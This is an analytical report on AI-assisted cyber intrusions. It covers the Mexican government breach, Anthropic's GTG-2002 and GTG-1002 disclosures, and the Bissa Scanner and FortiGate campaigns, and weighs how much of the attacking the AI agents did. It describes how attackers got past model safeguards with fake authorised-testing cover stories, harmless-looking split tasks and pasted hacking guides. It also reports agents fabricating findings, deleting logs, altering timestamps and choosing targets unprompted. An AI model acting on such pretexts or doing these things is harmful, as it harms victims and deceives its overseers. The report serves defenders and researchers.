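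Several accounts confuse the two models. In its press release, Check Point seems to connect the 5,317 commands with the analysis of stolen data, and Live Science makes the same connection. Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico* quotes Simpson's remark about the reports before it mentions ChatGPT, so readers will think Claude wrote them. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, helped Gambit with part of the investigation and examined the attacker's scripts. Its report *AI in the Breach* calls Claude the "primary technical executor" and attributes the analytical work to OpenAI's models. Claude Code therefore ran the 5,317 commands, and GPT-4.1 wrote the 2,597 reports.

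Dragos also describes a program of about 17,000 lines, written entirely by Claude, that the attacker used to collect passwords, search databases and move between machines. Its length suggests that it is the program that fed data to GPT-4.1, which would mean that Claude wrote the software through which the attacker used another company's model.

### What the ratios show

Gambit's counts of 1,088 instructions, 5,317 commands and 34 sessions work out to about 4.9 commands per instruction, with an average of 32 instructions and about 156 commands per session.

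The attacker averaged 32 instructions per session, too many for someone who set a goal and walked away. Trend Micro reports that the attacker supervised the agent, and interrupted and corrected it when it went in the wrong direction.

The averages are much weaker evidence of how long the agent worked alone. Suppose 1,000 of the instructions led to one command each and the other 88 led to about 49 each, for the same total of 5,317. The agent would then have executed 81% of the commands in long runs without a person involved. If every instruction had instead led to four or five commands, the attacker would have been checking the work constantly. Both cases have the same average, so distinguishing them would require knowing how many commands followed each instruction.

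A single command can do anything from listing the files in a folder to starting a script that tries thousands of passwords, so the 5,317 commands may have caused far more than 5,317 actions.

The attacker also had the agent keep written notes on each victim, according to Trend Micro. The agent could read these notes in a later session and resume unfinished work without the attacker explaining it again, which reduced the number of instructions needed.

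Trend Micro's dates are better evidence of speed than any of these ratios. The conversations it read show the attacker compromising six Mexican government bodies in nine days, from 27 December to 4 January. The average of roughly 100 commands a day over the whole campaign does not reflect this burst. A skilled team might have managed the same, but it would be very fast for one person.

### The 75% figure

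Gambit says that Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote activity. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* describes this as a share of the commands sent to government computers. It credits the figure to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican*, which got it from Gambit, so neither article is independent evidence for the figure.

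The 75% share and the count of 5,317 AI-executed commands probably cover different sets of commands. The agent could also run commands on the attacker's own server, for example to write or test a script, and those would be among the AI-executed commands but not among the remote ones. The total therefore can't be reliably calculated by treating 5,317 as 75% of it, which would give about 7,100 commands, some 1,800 of them from the attacker or from other software.

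The 75% figure is plausible and fits Dragos's description of Claude as the main executor, though it leaves a quarter of the remote activity to something other than Claude. Cybersecurity Dive (2026), citing Gambit, reports that the attacker broke into several of the victims manually. For those victims, even the weak reading of "AI runs attacks" applies only after the break-in. Whatever its exact basis, the figure measures only how much of the execution Claude carried out.

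### The water utility

The agent showed the most initiative at the water utility that serves the Monterrey area. Gambit asked Dragos to examine this part of the breach, and Dragos reviewed more than 350 files, most of them AI-written malicious scripts.

The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server running a gateway between the office network and the utility's operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps. According to Dragos, the attacker had shown no interest in such systems and no real knowledge of them. Claude identified the gateway, rated it as an important target and found that a single password protected its login page. It then researched the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and used the list in an automated attack on the login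 page.

The attack failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever reached the control systems, so the case doesn't show that AI can take over a water supply. But the agent did identify a valuable target that the attacker probably would have missed. Dragos says it did so within hours of gaining access to the office network, and that people working by hand usually take considerably longer.

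Dragos sells products for monitoring industrial networks and recommends such monitoring in the same post. But it also plays down the wider danger, saying that public discussion has amplified "fear and hype", that it has not seen AI autonomously compromise and disrupt infrastructure, and that current models offer attackers no new techniques against industrial systems. This makes its account of Claude's initiative easier to believe. The main uncertainty is how closely the attacker was watching. Claude may have attacked the login page within one long run, or the attacker may have read about the gateway and typed an approval first.

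Trend Micro also reports that at some targets the agent found no way to move from the first machine to others, because the victims had configured their systems well.

### Who the attacker was

Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. Gambit told Bloomberg that it did not believe a foreign government was involved. Trend Micro concluded that the attacker spoke Spanish, but it could not tell whether the attacker was one person or a group.

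Accounts differ on how many people carried out the breach. Check Point Research and most of the press describe a lone attacker, but Live Science, also citing Gambit, attributes the breach to "a small group of individuals". The servers show which accounts and machines were used, but it is harder to tell from them how many people were using them. A single attacker is the more common account and may well be right. Check Point uses the breach to argue that one person can now replace a team, and that comparison would be considerably weaker if two or three people had shared the same tools.

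The motive is also less certain than Check Point suggests. Check Point Research called the breach "financially motivated criminal use" in its May digest. But Gambit told Bloomberg in February that the attacker wanted a large number of government identities, and that it was unclear what, if anything, the attacker had done with them. In a Gambit blog post that month, Simpson said the attacker "may have been focused on" government identities and ways to create false ones.

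Some evidence does suggest a financial motive. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* describes a system the attacker built to forge tax compliance certificates from live government data, which would be easy to sell. The attacker also went after the private keys behind Mexico's electronic signature, according to Thomson Reuters, and Trend Micro saw the same attacker target private companies in finance, aviation and retail. But none of this evidence includes a sale, a ransom demand or a payment. When Sela wrote about the attacks on online retailers in September, with more than 600,000 stolen credit card records as evidence, he did call that attacker "financially motivated". Check Point's use of that label for the Mexican breach is a reasonable inference, but Gambit's statements only partly support it.

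This slightly weakens Check Point's claim that AI-run attacks have spread from states to ordinary criminals. The breach still shows that an attacker with no known state backing can use commercial AI in this way, but it doesn't establish that the attacker was motivated by profit.

### The companies and agencies respond

According to The Star, Anthropic said in February that it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. Its representative confirmed that the attacker had eventually got past Claude's safeguards, and said that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, included probes that can disrupt misuse. The confirmation is valuable evidence because Anthropic can examine its own records and had little reason to admit the misuse if it had not happened.

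OpenAI also banned the attacker's accounts, but it said its tools had refused the attempts to break its rules. That is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports. OpenAI's statement and Gambit's account could both be true if OpenAI meant only direct requests for help with hacking, since a request to summarise a server's contents can look like ordinary office work. If OpenAI meant all of the attacker's use, one of them must be wrong.

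The Mexican institutions mostly denied being breached. The tax authority said it had reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months. Jalisco's state government denied a breach of its own systems and said that only federal networks were affected. This contradicts the tax authority's denial if Jalisco was referring to that authority.

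Despite these denials, the intrusions almost certainly took place, because two security companies read the attacker's conversations and Anthropic confirmed the misuse. The denials deserve some weight, since the agencies know their own systems and Gambit's evidence comes from the attacker's side, but they are a better reason to doubt the exact number of stolen records than to doubt the intrusions. The agencies have obvious reasons not to admit such a loss, and they made these statements before Gambit published its technical report. Clean logs prove little here, because the attacker had asked Claude to delete logs and command histories. Check Point Research notes that the agent also altered file timestamps on at least one server, which hides when someone changed a file.

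Similar attacks on Mexico continued after the accounts were banned. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced a campaign from February to June 2026 against Mexican federal ministries, a transport organisation and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The attackers ran a chat program on their own server that can connect to models from several companies, so losing one account would not necessarily have stopped them. Unit 42 compares the campaign with Gambit's case but does not say that the same attackers were behind both.

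### The five questions

The attacker decided what to look for and had the final say on targets, but Claude suggested some of the victims. According to Simpson, the attacker asked Claude where else to find government identities and which other systems to look in, and some of the break-ins may have been opportunistic.

The attacker set tasks through 1,088 instructions, often with the help of GPT-4.1's reports. Claude chose the smaller steps within a task, and at the water utility it also found a target that nobody had asked for.

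Claude Code executed about three quarters of the remote commands, by Gambit's count. The attacker broke into several agencies by hand.

**Who corrected errors?** Both Claude and the attacker did. Dragos describes Claude testing its tools and rewriting them when they failed, and in two days Claude turned a basic program for controlling hacked machines into one fit for serious use. An agent that repairs its own scripts saves an attacker a great deal of time, but this attacker still had to step in when Claude was working on the wrong thing.

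GPT-4.1 sorted the data and suggested how to use it in the attack. The attacker decided to steal identities and forge certificates, and nobody knows what happened to the rest.

The weak reading of "AI runs attacks" fits most of the breach, except the break-ins the attacker carried out by hand. In places the agent went beyond that reading by choosing steps and fixing mistakes as well as executing commands. The strong reading doesn't fit. Check Point's description of AI as the "operational core" of the attack is defensible, since the attacker could hardly have worked at this speed without it. But the attacker kept giving the agent instructions in session after session, so Check Point's later claim that the human merely "set the architecture in motion" isn't defensible.

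## Anthropic's earlier reports of AI-run intrusions

Anthropic described AI as an operator eleven months before Check Point did. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code as both "technical consultant and active operator". In November, Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. Both accounts come from the company that makes the model, and the second started a public argument about how much of it to believe.

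### The extortion case of August 2025

The criminal, whom Anthropic calls GTG-2002, may have hit at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal copied victims' files and threatened to publish them, rather than locking them as many extortion gangs do. Anthropic gives the demands as $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin in one passage, but says in another that they sometimes exceeded $500,000. It does not report whether anyone paid.

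The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions that contained a cover story about authorised security testing, a list of attack methods, and rules for choosing which targets to attack first. Claude Code then scanned thousands of the gateways that staff use to connect from home, collected passwords inside the victims' networks, and disguised malicious programs so that Windows' built-in antivirus would miss them. After the theft, it studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes.

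Anthropic says the file was only a guide and that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including which data to take. Anthropic's own examples suggest that Claude had a more modest role in the strategy. One is a "profit plan" that lists several ways to make money from a victim, such as extorting the organisation, selling the data or blackmailing individual donors, and such a list is useful only if someone else chooses among them.

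The examples are also labelled "simulated", so they show what the material looked like but are not the session records. Anthropic gives no count of instructions or commands, so it is impossible to tell how often the criminal stepped in.

Anthropic's description of the case changed within three months. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told The Verge in August that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In November, Anthropic wrote that in the same case people had "remained very much in the loop directing operations". By then it had a new case to present as an escalation, which gave it a reason to play down the old one. But the November description also fits the profit plans better.

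### How GTG-1002 worked

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the full account of the espionage campaign. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days tracing it and banning accounts. The attackers had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

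Some coverage counted attempted breaches as successful ones. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by saying the group breached at least 30 organisations. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress in December that most of the attempts failed. His testimony is in the hearing transcript, the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

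The attackers first built a framework, a program that divided each attack into small tasks, assigned them to many copies of Claude Code and tracked the results. The copies used ordinary security tools, mostly free, such as network scanners and password crackers. Each task looked harmless by itself, and the attackers told Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm test its clients' defences. They also hid where their connections came from. Graham said these measures were why Anthropic took up to two weeks from the first confirmed attack to notice the campaign.

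Anthropic divides the work into six stages:

1. **Choosing a target.** A person enters the name of an organisation or its network.
2. **Scouting.** Claude maps the target's systems, often for several targets at once, and reports back.
3. **Finding a way in.** Claude looks for a flaw, writes an exploit and tests it. A person reads the findings and approves the break-in.
4. **Moving through the network.** Claude collects passwords and tries them on other systems. A person reviews the passwords and authorises access to the most sensitive systems.
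5. **Taking data.** Claude searches databases, extracts their contents and sorts them by intelligence value. A person approves the final selection.
6. **Keeping records.** Claude writes notes throughout, so that the attackers can resume later or pass their access to another team.

In its summary post of the same title, Anthropic estimates "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". Klein told CyberScoop that Claude moved past scouting only after a person had reviewed the results. One passage in the full report gives a different impression, describing a framework that "autonomously progressed" from scouting to data theft. Graham's testimony supports Klein's account, so Claude probably did stop and wait for approval.

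The last human approval may have come too late to protect the data. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude creates a hidden account for later access and downloads the results to a "local system" before a person approves what to take. If that system belonged to the attackers, the data had already left the victim's network.

Anthropic says Claude also "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. If an agent falsely reported having the freight company's database password, the attacker would have to test the password or waste time on a plan that depended on it. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

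As in the Mexican breach, such false reports can mislead investigators. Anthropic says it validated the successful intrusions but does not explain how. It also says its investigators used Claude "extensively" to analyse the data.

### What the 80–90% measures

Anthropic describes its best-known figure, 80–90%, in several ways. According to the full report, AI did 80–90% of "all tactical work", and people contributed 10–20% of "total effort". According to the summary post, AI performed 80–90% "of the campaign". Graham told Congress that Claude automated 80–90% of the campaign's tasks, and that the remaining tasks were reviewing its output and directing it.

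Tactical work, which means carrying out the steps of an attack, such as scanning a network or trying a password, is only part of the total effort. The total would also include building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part of the system and "human intensive", setting up the accounts and hidden connections, and whatever the other teams did with the access they received. Anthropic sees only what passes through Claude, so it can't measure the total. "Tactical work", the wording Check Point repeats in its July report, is therefore the most defensible version.

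Even for tactical work, the figure is an estimate that Anthropic inferred from the pace of activity, the volume of requests and patterns of use. It does not publish a calculation, and the working times in its two examples do not match the percentage. In the first, Claude spends one to four hours finding and using a flaw, and a person spends two to ten minutes. In the second, Claude spends two to six hours on a database, and a person spends five to twenty minutes. If the shortest human times go with the shortest Claude times, and the longest with the longest, people did 3–5% of the work by time, not 10–20%. The percentage is best read as a judgement that AI carried out most of the steps.

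The share of the work that AI does is also a poor measure of who controls an operation. A person who spends two minutes approving an exploit has done almost none of the work but has still decided whether the break-in happens.

On 14 November, the day after publication, Anthropic changed its summary post's description of the AI's speed from "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The original overstated the speed perhaps a thousandfold. The error matters because Anthropic argues that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model". The corrected rate is still too fast for a person typing, so software must have generated the requests. But the attackers ran many copies of Claude at once, and twenty agents working at an ordinary pace could together produce several requests a second, so the rate does not show how long any of them worked without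 supervision.

Klein told CyberScoop that the attackers mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, and Graham added that they observed lunch breaks and Chinese national holidays. Anthropic offers this as evidence that the attackers were Chinese. The schedule is also odd for a system that needs a person only every few hours, since it could have kept running through lunch. The attackers may have watched it more closely than four to six decisions would suggest, or the pattern may show when people logged in rather than when Claude was working. Anthropic has not published enough to tell.

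### Who decided what

The five questions are easier to answer for GTG-1002 than for the Mexican breach because the framework gave people and AI fixed roles. But the evidence is weaker, since all of it comes from Anthropic.

People chose which organisations to attack. Inside a network, Claude picked which systems to try, and people made the final decision on the most sensitive ones.

Claude chose the small steps within a stage, and people approved the important moves from one stage to another. The framework, an ordinary program that people had written in advance, put the tasks in order. Some of what looks like an AI's planning may therefore have been the attackers' own planning, written into that program.

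Claude carried out nearly all the steps, using the tools the attackers had connected to it. It corrected some errors itself by testing whether an exploit worked before recommending it, but people had to catch its false claims. Claude sorted the stolen data, and people decided what to keep and who would use the access next.

GTG-1002 involved less human direction than the Mexican breach, where the attacker typed 1,088 instructions against nine agencies, or about 120 for each. If a "campaign" in Anthropic's estimate means an attack on one organisation, GTG-1002 needed only four to six human decisions per organisation. The comparison is rough, because one decision could take several messages and many of the Mexican instructions were probably minor. Still, the weak reading of "AI runs attacks" fits GTG-1002 well. The strong reading fits long stretches between approvals but not the whole operation,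 because the attack would have stalled at the next approval if the people had walked away.

The House Homeland Security Committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) calls the campaign "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous". That is more accurate than Anthropic's phrase, "largely executed without human intervention".

### The dispute over the evidence

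Anthropic published no indicators of compromise for GTG-1002 and did not name the victims or the tools. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections" and that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quotes Beaumont's suspicion that the company left out indicators to avoid being "called out".

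A security specialist known as djnn made the fullest version of this complaint, which The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes at length. djnn argued that such reports are meant to let others find the same attack on their own networks. They would normally list internet addresses, file fingerprints, the attackers' tools and advice for potential victims, but Anthropic provided almost nothing that outsiders could verify.

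Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with whom it has information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them publicly. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI companies. This answers the criticism that Anthropic gave defenders nothing, but only for those who received the indicators. Everyone else had to rely on Anthropic's account, and BleepingComputer got no answer when it asked for technical details.

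Published indicators would have settled less than the critics implied. They could have confirmed that the break-ins happened and perhaps who was behind them, but not the 80–90% figure, since such traces rarely show whether an agent was involved. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but asked for more relevant evidence, namely instructions, code samples, failures and information on how often people had stepped in. Anthropic holds this kind of evidence. Its monitoring is a very good source on what Claude did, but it is a single source, and the company published its conclusions without the records behind them.

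Beaumont is right that the techniques were familiar, and Anthropic agrees. The company wrote that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and Graham said that they used no fundamentally new methods. A commentator at Lawfare, a site on national security law and policy, considered this "exactly what we'd expect". An agent can run an old tool as easily as a new one, so the objection doesn't affect the claim about who did the work, though it suggests that existing defences could have caught much of it. Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the report "marketing guff" and pointed out that many organisations still don't install fixes or require strong passwords, so attackers get in with simple scripts.

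Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta had released open models, so LeCun had an interest in the debate too. The case also does little to support restricting open models, since the attackers used a closed one. But Anthropic did use it politically when Graham cited the campaign in Congress to argue that the United States should keep advanced chips from China.

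The claim that the attackers worked for the Chinese state also drew doubts. The Grugq, a well-known security researcher, asked why China's hackers would need Anthropic if China is doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought a state group would have built its own system rather than use one from a company likely to detect it, and suggested that the attackers wanted to be seen. A simpler explanation is that Claude worked better than the alternatives. Check Point Research's July report found that attackers who run open models on their own machines get worse results, and that most return to commercial products despite the risk. Anthropic bases its attribution on the attackers' infrastructure, targets and working hours. Klein said there was further evidence that could not be made public, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it.

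Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), gives defenders more to use, with a section of indicators of compromise for a Russian espionage campaign.

### What Check Point added

| | Extortion case, August 2025 | GTG-1002, November 2025 | Check Point's claim, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | One criminal | Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | State-linked groups and ordinary criminals |
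| Targets | At least 17 organisations | Roughly 30, with a handful breached | No total; the cases include GTG-1002 and nine Mexican agencies |
| AI's share of the work | No figure | 80–90% of tactical work | No overall figure; 5,317 commands in the Mexican breach |
| Human decisions | Not counted | Perhaps 4–6 per campaign | "Minimal human direction"; 1,088 instructions in the Mexican breach |
| Evidence | Anthropic's monitoring, with simulated examples | Anthropic's monitoring, with no public indicators | Other organisations' reports, some based on attackers' own servers |

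Most of Check Point's argument was already public in 2025. That August, Anthropic wrote that AI was performing attacks and "not just advising on how to carry them out", and that one person with AI could have the impact of a whole criminal team. In November, Klein estimated that GTG-1002's attackers would otherwise have needed a team of about ten people.

The August case also undermines Check Point Research's July claim that the practice "has spread from nation states to ordinary cyber criminals". That case, the first of Anthropic's two, involved a criminal, and Anthropic disclosed it before detecting the state-sponsored campaign. Check Point links to Anthropic's August publication elsewhere in the report, as a source on the misuse of commercial models, but omits the extortion case from its passage on live intrusions.

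The Mexican breach looks more like a larger version of the August 2025 extortion than a copy of GTG-1002, the more autonomous Chinese campaign. Check Point writes that the Mexican attacker "ran the same architecture" as GTG-1002, and could argue that this method is what spread. But the attacker had no comparable framework for dividing up the work and waiting for approvals. By Check Point's own account, the attacker pasted a hacking guide into Claude Code's standing instructions and then typed further instructions. The August 2025 extortionist worked in much the same way.

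The main advance by July 2026 was better evidence. Anthropic's two disclosures in 2025 both came from monitoring its own model. Check Point had better grounds for its claim than Anthropic had given the public eight months earlier, because Gambit had recovered the attacker's session records in the Mexican case.

In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that the operating model it had documented in November 2025 had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". It also said that it had chosen its most notable cases rather than typical ones, and that people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

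## Two campaigns in which AI supported the attacker

In GTG-1002 and the Mexican breach, an agent executed commands on victims' machines. Check Point also lists Bissa Scanner, which harvested passwords on a large scale, and the FortiGate break-ins under the heading "AI as a live attack operator", but the agent's role in these two campaigns is much less clear. Both attackers used Claude but relied heavily on software that would have worked without it.

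### Ordinary automation and AI decisions

Criminals automated attacks long before language models existed. Suppose someone writes a program that checks a million websites for the flaw in the freight company's booking software and breaks in wherever it finds it. The program might break into the freight company's site while its author is asleep. Nobody directs that break-in as it happens, but the program doesn't use AI. It follows instructions its author wrote in advance for each situation.

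An agent, by contrast, can react to things its user did not foresee. If an administrator left a password on the web server and the scanning program's author had not thought of that possibility, the program would miss it, but an agent could still find the password and try it.

A model can also write the scanning program. AI has then helped prepare the attack, but the finished program follows its rules just as it would if a person had written them. If the attacker lost access to the model halfway through, ordinary software would keep running and an agent would stop, which is one way to tell the cases apart.

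### Bissa Scanner

The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) is based on a server with more than 13,000 files that the attacker left open to the internet. According to iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op*, the analysts were Zach Stanford of Microsoft and Renzon Cruz of Unit 42, and the server had been active since at least September 2025. The scanner sent its alerts to a private Telegram chat whose only members were a bot and one person, which suggests a single attacker.

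The scanner works in a fixed sequence:

1. It downloads lists of targets and an assignment that specifies which exploit to use.
2. It tries the exploit on each target. The main one uses React2Shell, a flaw in software that many companies use to build websites.
3. Where the exploit works, the scanner searches the server for passwords, cloud access keys, database logins and cryptocurrency wallets.
4. It sends the attacker one line per victim, giving the victim's identity, the level of access gained and the kinds of secrets found.
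5. It bundles the stolen files and uploads them to online storage.

None of these steps needs a language model. The scanner covered millions of targets, and its logs record more than 900 confirmed break-ins, a success rate below one in a thousand. Having a model study every target would be slow and expensive, whereas a fixed exploit costs almost nothing per attempt.

The stolen files were mostly .env files, in which developers store the passwords and keys that a web application needs. Keys for AI services such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's were the largest category. The scanner took the files from servers it had broken into. Check Point Research wrote in July that the campaign took AI logins from more than 30,000 such files, but it wrongly described them as "accidentally left exposed online". The DFIR Report counted over 30,000 distinct filenames in archives from 10 to 21 April 2026. Those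 files held credentials of every kind, so the figure is not a count of stolen AI logins.

In its May digest, Check Point Research wrote that the attacker harvested the files "specifically" for AI credentials. The scanner's search list suggests a broader aim. AI keys may have been the most common find because so many new web applications use AI services, though the attacker could use or sell them.

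### What Claude did for the attacker

The evidence of AI's role is good, because the server held transcripts of the attacker's work with Claude Code. In them, Claude read the scanner's code, investigated why it missed some targets, reviewed performance tests and planned improvements. It also documented the project well enough for someone to rebuild part of the software that fetches targets. Claude was doing a programmer's job, and the scanner would have kept breaking into servers even if Anthropic had closed the attacker's account.

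OpenClaw's role is harder to assess. It is an open-source assistant that can act on a person's computer, and the attacker had set it up with a Claude model, control of a web browser and a link to Telegram. The DFIR Report says in its summary that Claude Code and OpenClaw supported "exploitation activity and workflow orchestration", which could mean that OpenClaw started or supervised scans. But its detailed findings on OpenClaw mostly describe the configuration, which shows what OpenClaw could do on the attacker's own server but little about what it did.

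Check Point Research also says the AI tools helped prioritise the most valuable access. The DFIR Report attributes this mostly to the attacker, who tested stolen credentials and concentrated on financial, cryptocurrency and retail companies. The scanner scored its hits automatically. Claude may have helped improve that scoring, but The DFIR Report describes no case of Claude choosing a victim.

The attacker took much more than passwords from some victims. They stole bank details, tax records and social security numbers from a tax advisory firm, and the server also held payment data from a digital-asset company and payroll data from another firm. The DFIR Report could not establish how the attacker got into the last two, and it does not say whether AI helped with these deeper thefts. They are the least documented part of the campaign and the part where an agent would have been most useful.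 An agent may have done some of the work, but no published evidence shows that it did.

Check Point's own description of AI as "one step back from exploitation" is therefore accurate. Most of the transcripts show AI used as a development aid, so it is odd that the May digest ends by using Bissa Scanner to illustrate AI as "an attack component, not just as a development aid".

### The FortiGate campaign

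FortiGate devices are firewalls made by the American company Fortinet. Many also let staff connect to their employer's network from home, so anyone who controls one can enter that network and see how it is laid out.

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, reports that an attacker compromised more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker scanned the internet for administrators' login pages that the devices' owners had left exposed, then tried common passwords. The compromised devices had weak or reused passwords and no second check, such as a code sent to a phone, so the attacker did not need a flaw in the devices themselves.

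The number of firewalls is poor evidence that a model was making decisions, because 600 devices in 39 days is about 15 a day, which an ordinary script can manage. FortiBleed, a separate campaign against the same kind of device, also relied on reused and guessed passwords, and its attackers rented about 36 graphics processors to crack more. The summary of that campaign in SecuriTricks' *Inside the FortiBleed Open Directory* (2026) does not mention AI.

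AI mattered more after the login. The attacker copied each device's settings, which contained recoverable staff passwords, and used them to connect to the internal network. The attacker then targeted Active Directory, the Windows system that manages an organisation's accounts, and in several cases extracted its complete store of credentials. The attacker also targeted backup servers, as extortion gangs often do before locking a victim's files, though AWS does not report that this attacker locked any.

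### Two accounts of one campaign

For this case, Check Point cites a 21 February post on the security blog Cyber and Ramen rather than Amazon's post, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* dates to 20 February. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* says only that the blog describes what "appears to be the same" campaign.

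AWS and Cyber and Ramen almost certainly describe the same campaign. codexcg (2026), a blog that summarised the Cyber and Ramen post, gives the address of the exposed server, which is one of the two addresses AWS lists as the attacker's. Both accounts also describe the same scanning tools, the same interest in backup servers and an attacker who gave up on difficult targets. Risky Bulletin's *AI-driven hacking campaign breaches 600+ Fortinet devices* treats them as one campaign and notes that AWS left the AI products unnamed, while Cyber and Ramen and another research group identified Claude and DeepSeek. Since AWS and Cyber and Ramen both worked from files the attacker had left exposed, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

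The accounts give different numbers because CyberInsider counts all targets, including many that the attacker failed to break into. It says the attacker's software processed 2,516 devices and networks in 106 countries. AWS's figures are therefore the ones to use for break-ins. However, CyberInsider also says the software worked from stolen device settings. If each target had its own stolen settings, the attacker must have broken into far more than 600 devices.

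### Which parts needed a model

The division between ordinary automation and AI is unusually clear in two of the attacker's own programs. CHECKER2 was conventional software and did not need a language model. It took the settings from each victim's FortiGate device, tried to connect to the network behind it and mapped what it found, handling many victims at once. ARXON then passed the results to the language models DeepSeek and Claude. DeepSeek produced attack plans, and Claude assessed the weaknesses of particular machines.

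AWS describes these plans as step-by-step instructions with time estimates and expected success rates. In one case the attacker gave an AI service the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to get into systems that were still out of reach. The attacker was using the AI the way a person uses a chatbot, and AWS lists these findings under Check Point's old label, "AI as a force multiplier".

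Cyber and Ramen also found a settings file on the server that allowed Claude Code to run several attack tools, with a victim's login details already filled in. According to Ampcus Cyber's *AI-Powered Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Worldwide*, Claude could run these tools without the attacker approving each command. The attacker clearly meant to let an agent do hands-on work. But the file doesn't show what Claude actually ran, and neither account gives a count of commands like the 5,317 from the Mexican breach. Claude may have run many commands inside victims' networks or only a few.

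The attacker's server had also run CyberStrikeAI, an open-source platform for AI-driven security testing. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* reports that a scan showed the platform on the server and that traffic records showed the server contacting FortiGate devices. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attacker used the platform "to execute the attacks", but Team Cymru's evidence does not establish this, because an ordinary password-guessing script on the same server would have left the same traffic.

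### What happened at well-defended targets

AWS rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker, probably one person or a small group whose notes were in Russian, could run standard tools but could not adapt an exploit or work out why one had failed. AI made up for some of this by writing most of the attacker's software, in a quantity AWS would normally expect from a well-funded team.

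The attacker's notes record repeated failures against targets that had installed their updates or closed unnecessary connections. Some planned exploits did not apply to the victim's version of Windows or other software. The final assessment of one victim, whose network the attacker had already entered, described the important systems as "well-protected". The attacker usually moved on to an easier target.

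AWS sells security services and recommends several of them in the post, but its main advice is to use strong passwords, add a second login check and install updates, most of which costs little. The post also describes the attacker as mediocre, which doesn't make the threat sound more impressive. The failures date from early 2026, and an agent built on a later model might have overcome some of them.

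### The five questions for both campaigns

| Question | Bissa Scanner | FortiGate campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the target? | The scanner tried every address on its lists; the attacker chose which victims to pursue further | Scanning software found devices with weak passwords; inside a network, models suggested which machines to attack |
| Who chose the next step? | The scanner followed a fixed sequence; after that, apparently the attacker | DeepSeek and Claude proposed steps, and the attacker often followed them |
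| Who executed it? | The scanner; unclear for the deeper thefts | Conventional software and the attacker; Claude could run attack tools, but how often it did is unknown |
| Who corrected errors? | The attacker and Claude, in the scanner's code | Often nobody |
| Who decided what to do with the results? | The attacker | The attacker |

A conventional program did the break-ins in the Bissa Scanner case, so the case does not support even the weak reading of "AI runs attacks". It is good evidence, though, for Check Point's claim elsewhere in the report that AI now helps attackers build their tools.

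The FortiGate campaign does not support the strong reading, because the attacks stalled when a plan failed. It also doesn't fit well with the weak reading, in which a person decides and AI executes. In much of this campaign, AI made the decisions, or at least the plans, and a person carried out the plans with ordinary tools, sometimes badly. The weak reading may hold for the intrusions in which Claude Code used its permission to run attack tools, but nobody can say how many there were without session records or a count of commands.

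AWS describes the FortiGate attacker as probably motivated by money and unconnected to any state, so the case does give Check Point some evidence that ordinary criminals now use AI throughout an intrusion. The passage's remaining evidence that AI does the hands-on work is GTG-1002, the Mexican breach and the theft of a database in under an hour.

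## Attacks in which AI agents chose their own steps

The remaining case in Check Point's passage on live intrusions is the theft of a database. It may come closer than the Mexican breach to the strong reading, in which a person at most sets a goal. Two other cases from 2026 come closer still: an extortion attack that the security company Sysdig named JadePuffer, and ARTEX, a free hacking platform whose users can type a goal and leave the rest to agents.

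### From a known flaw to a copied database

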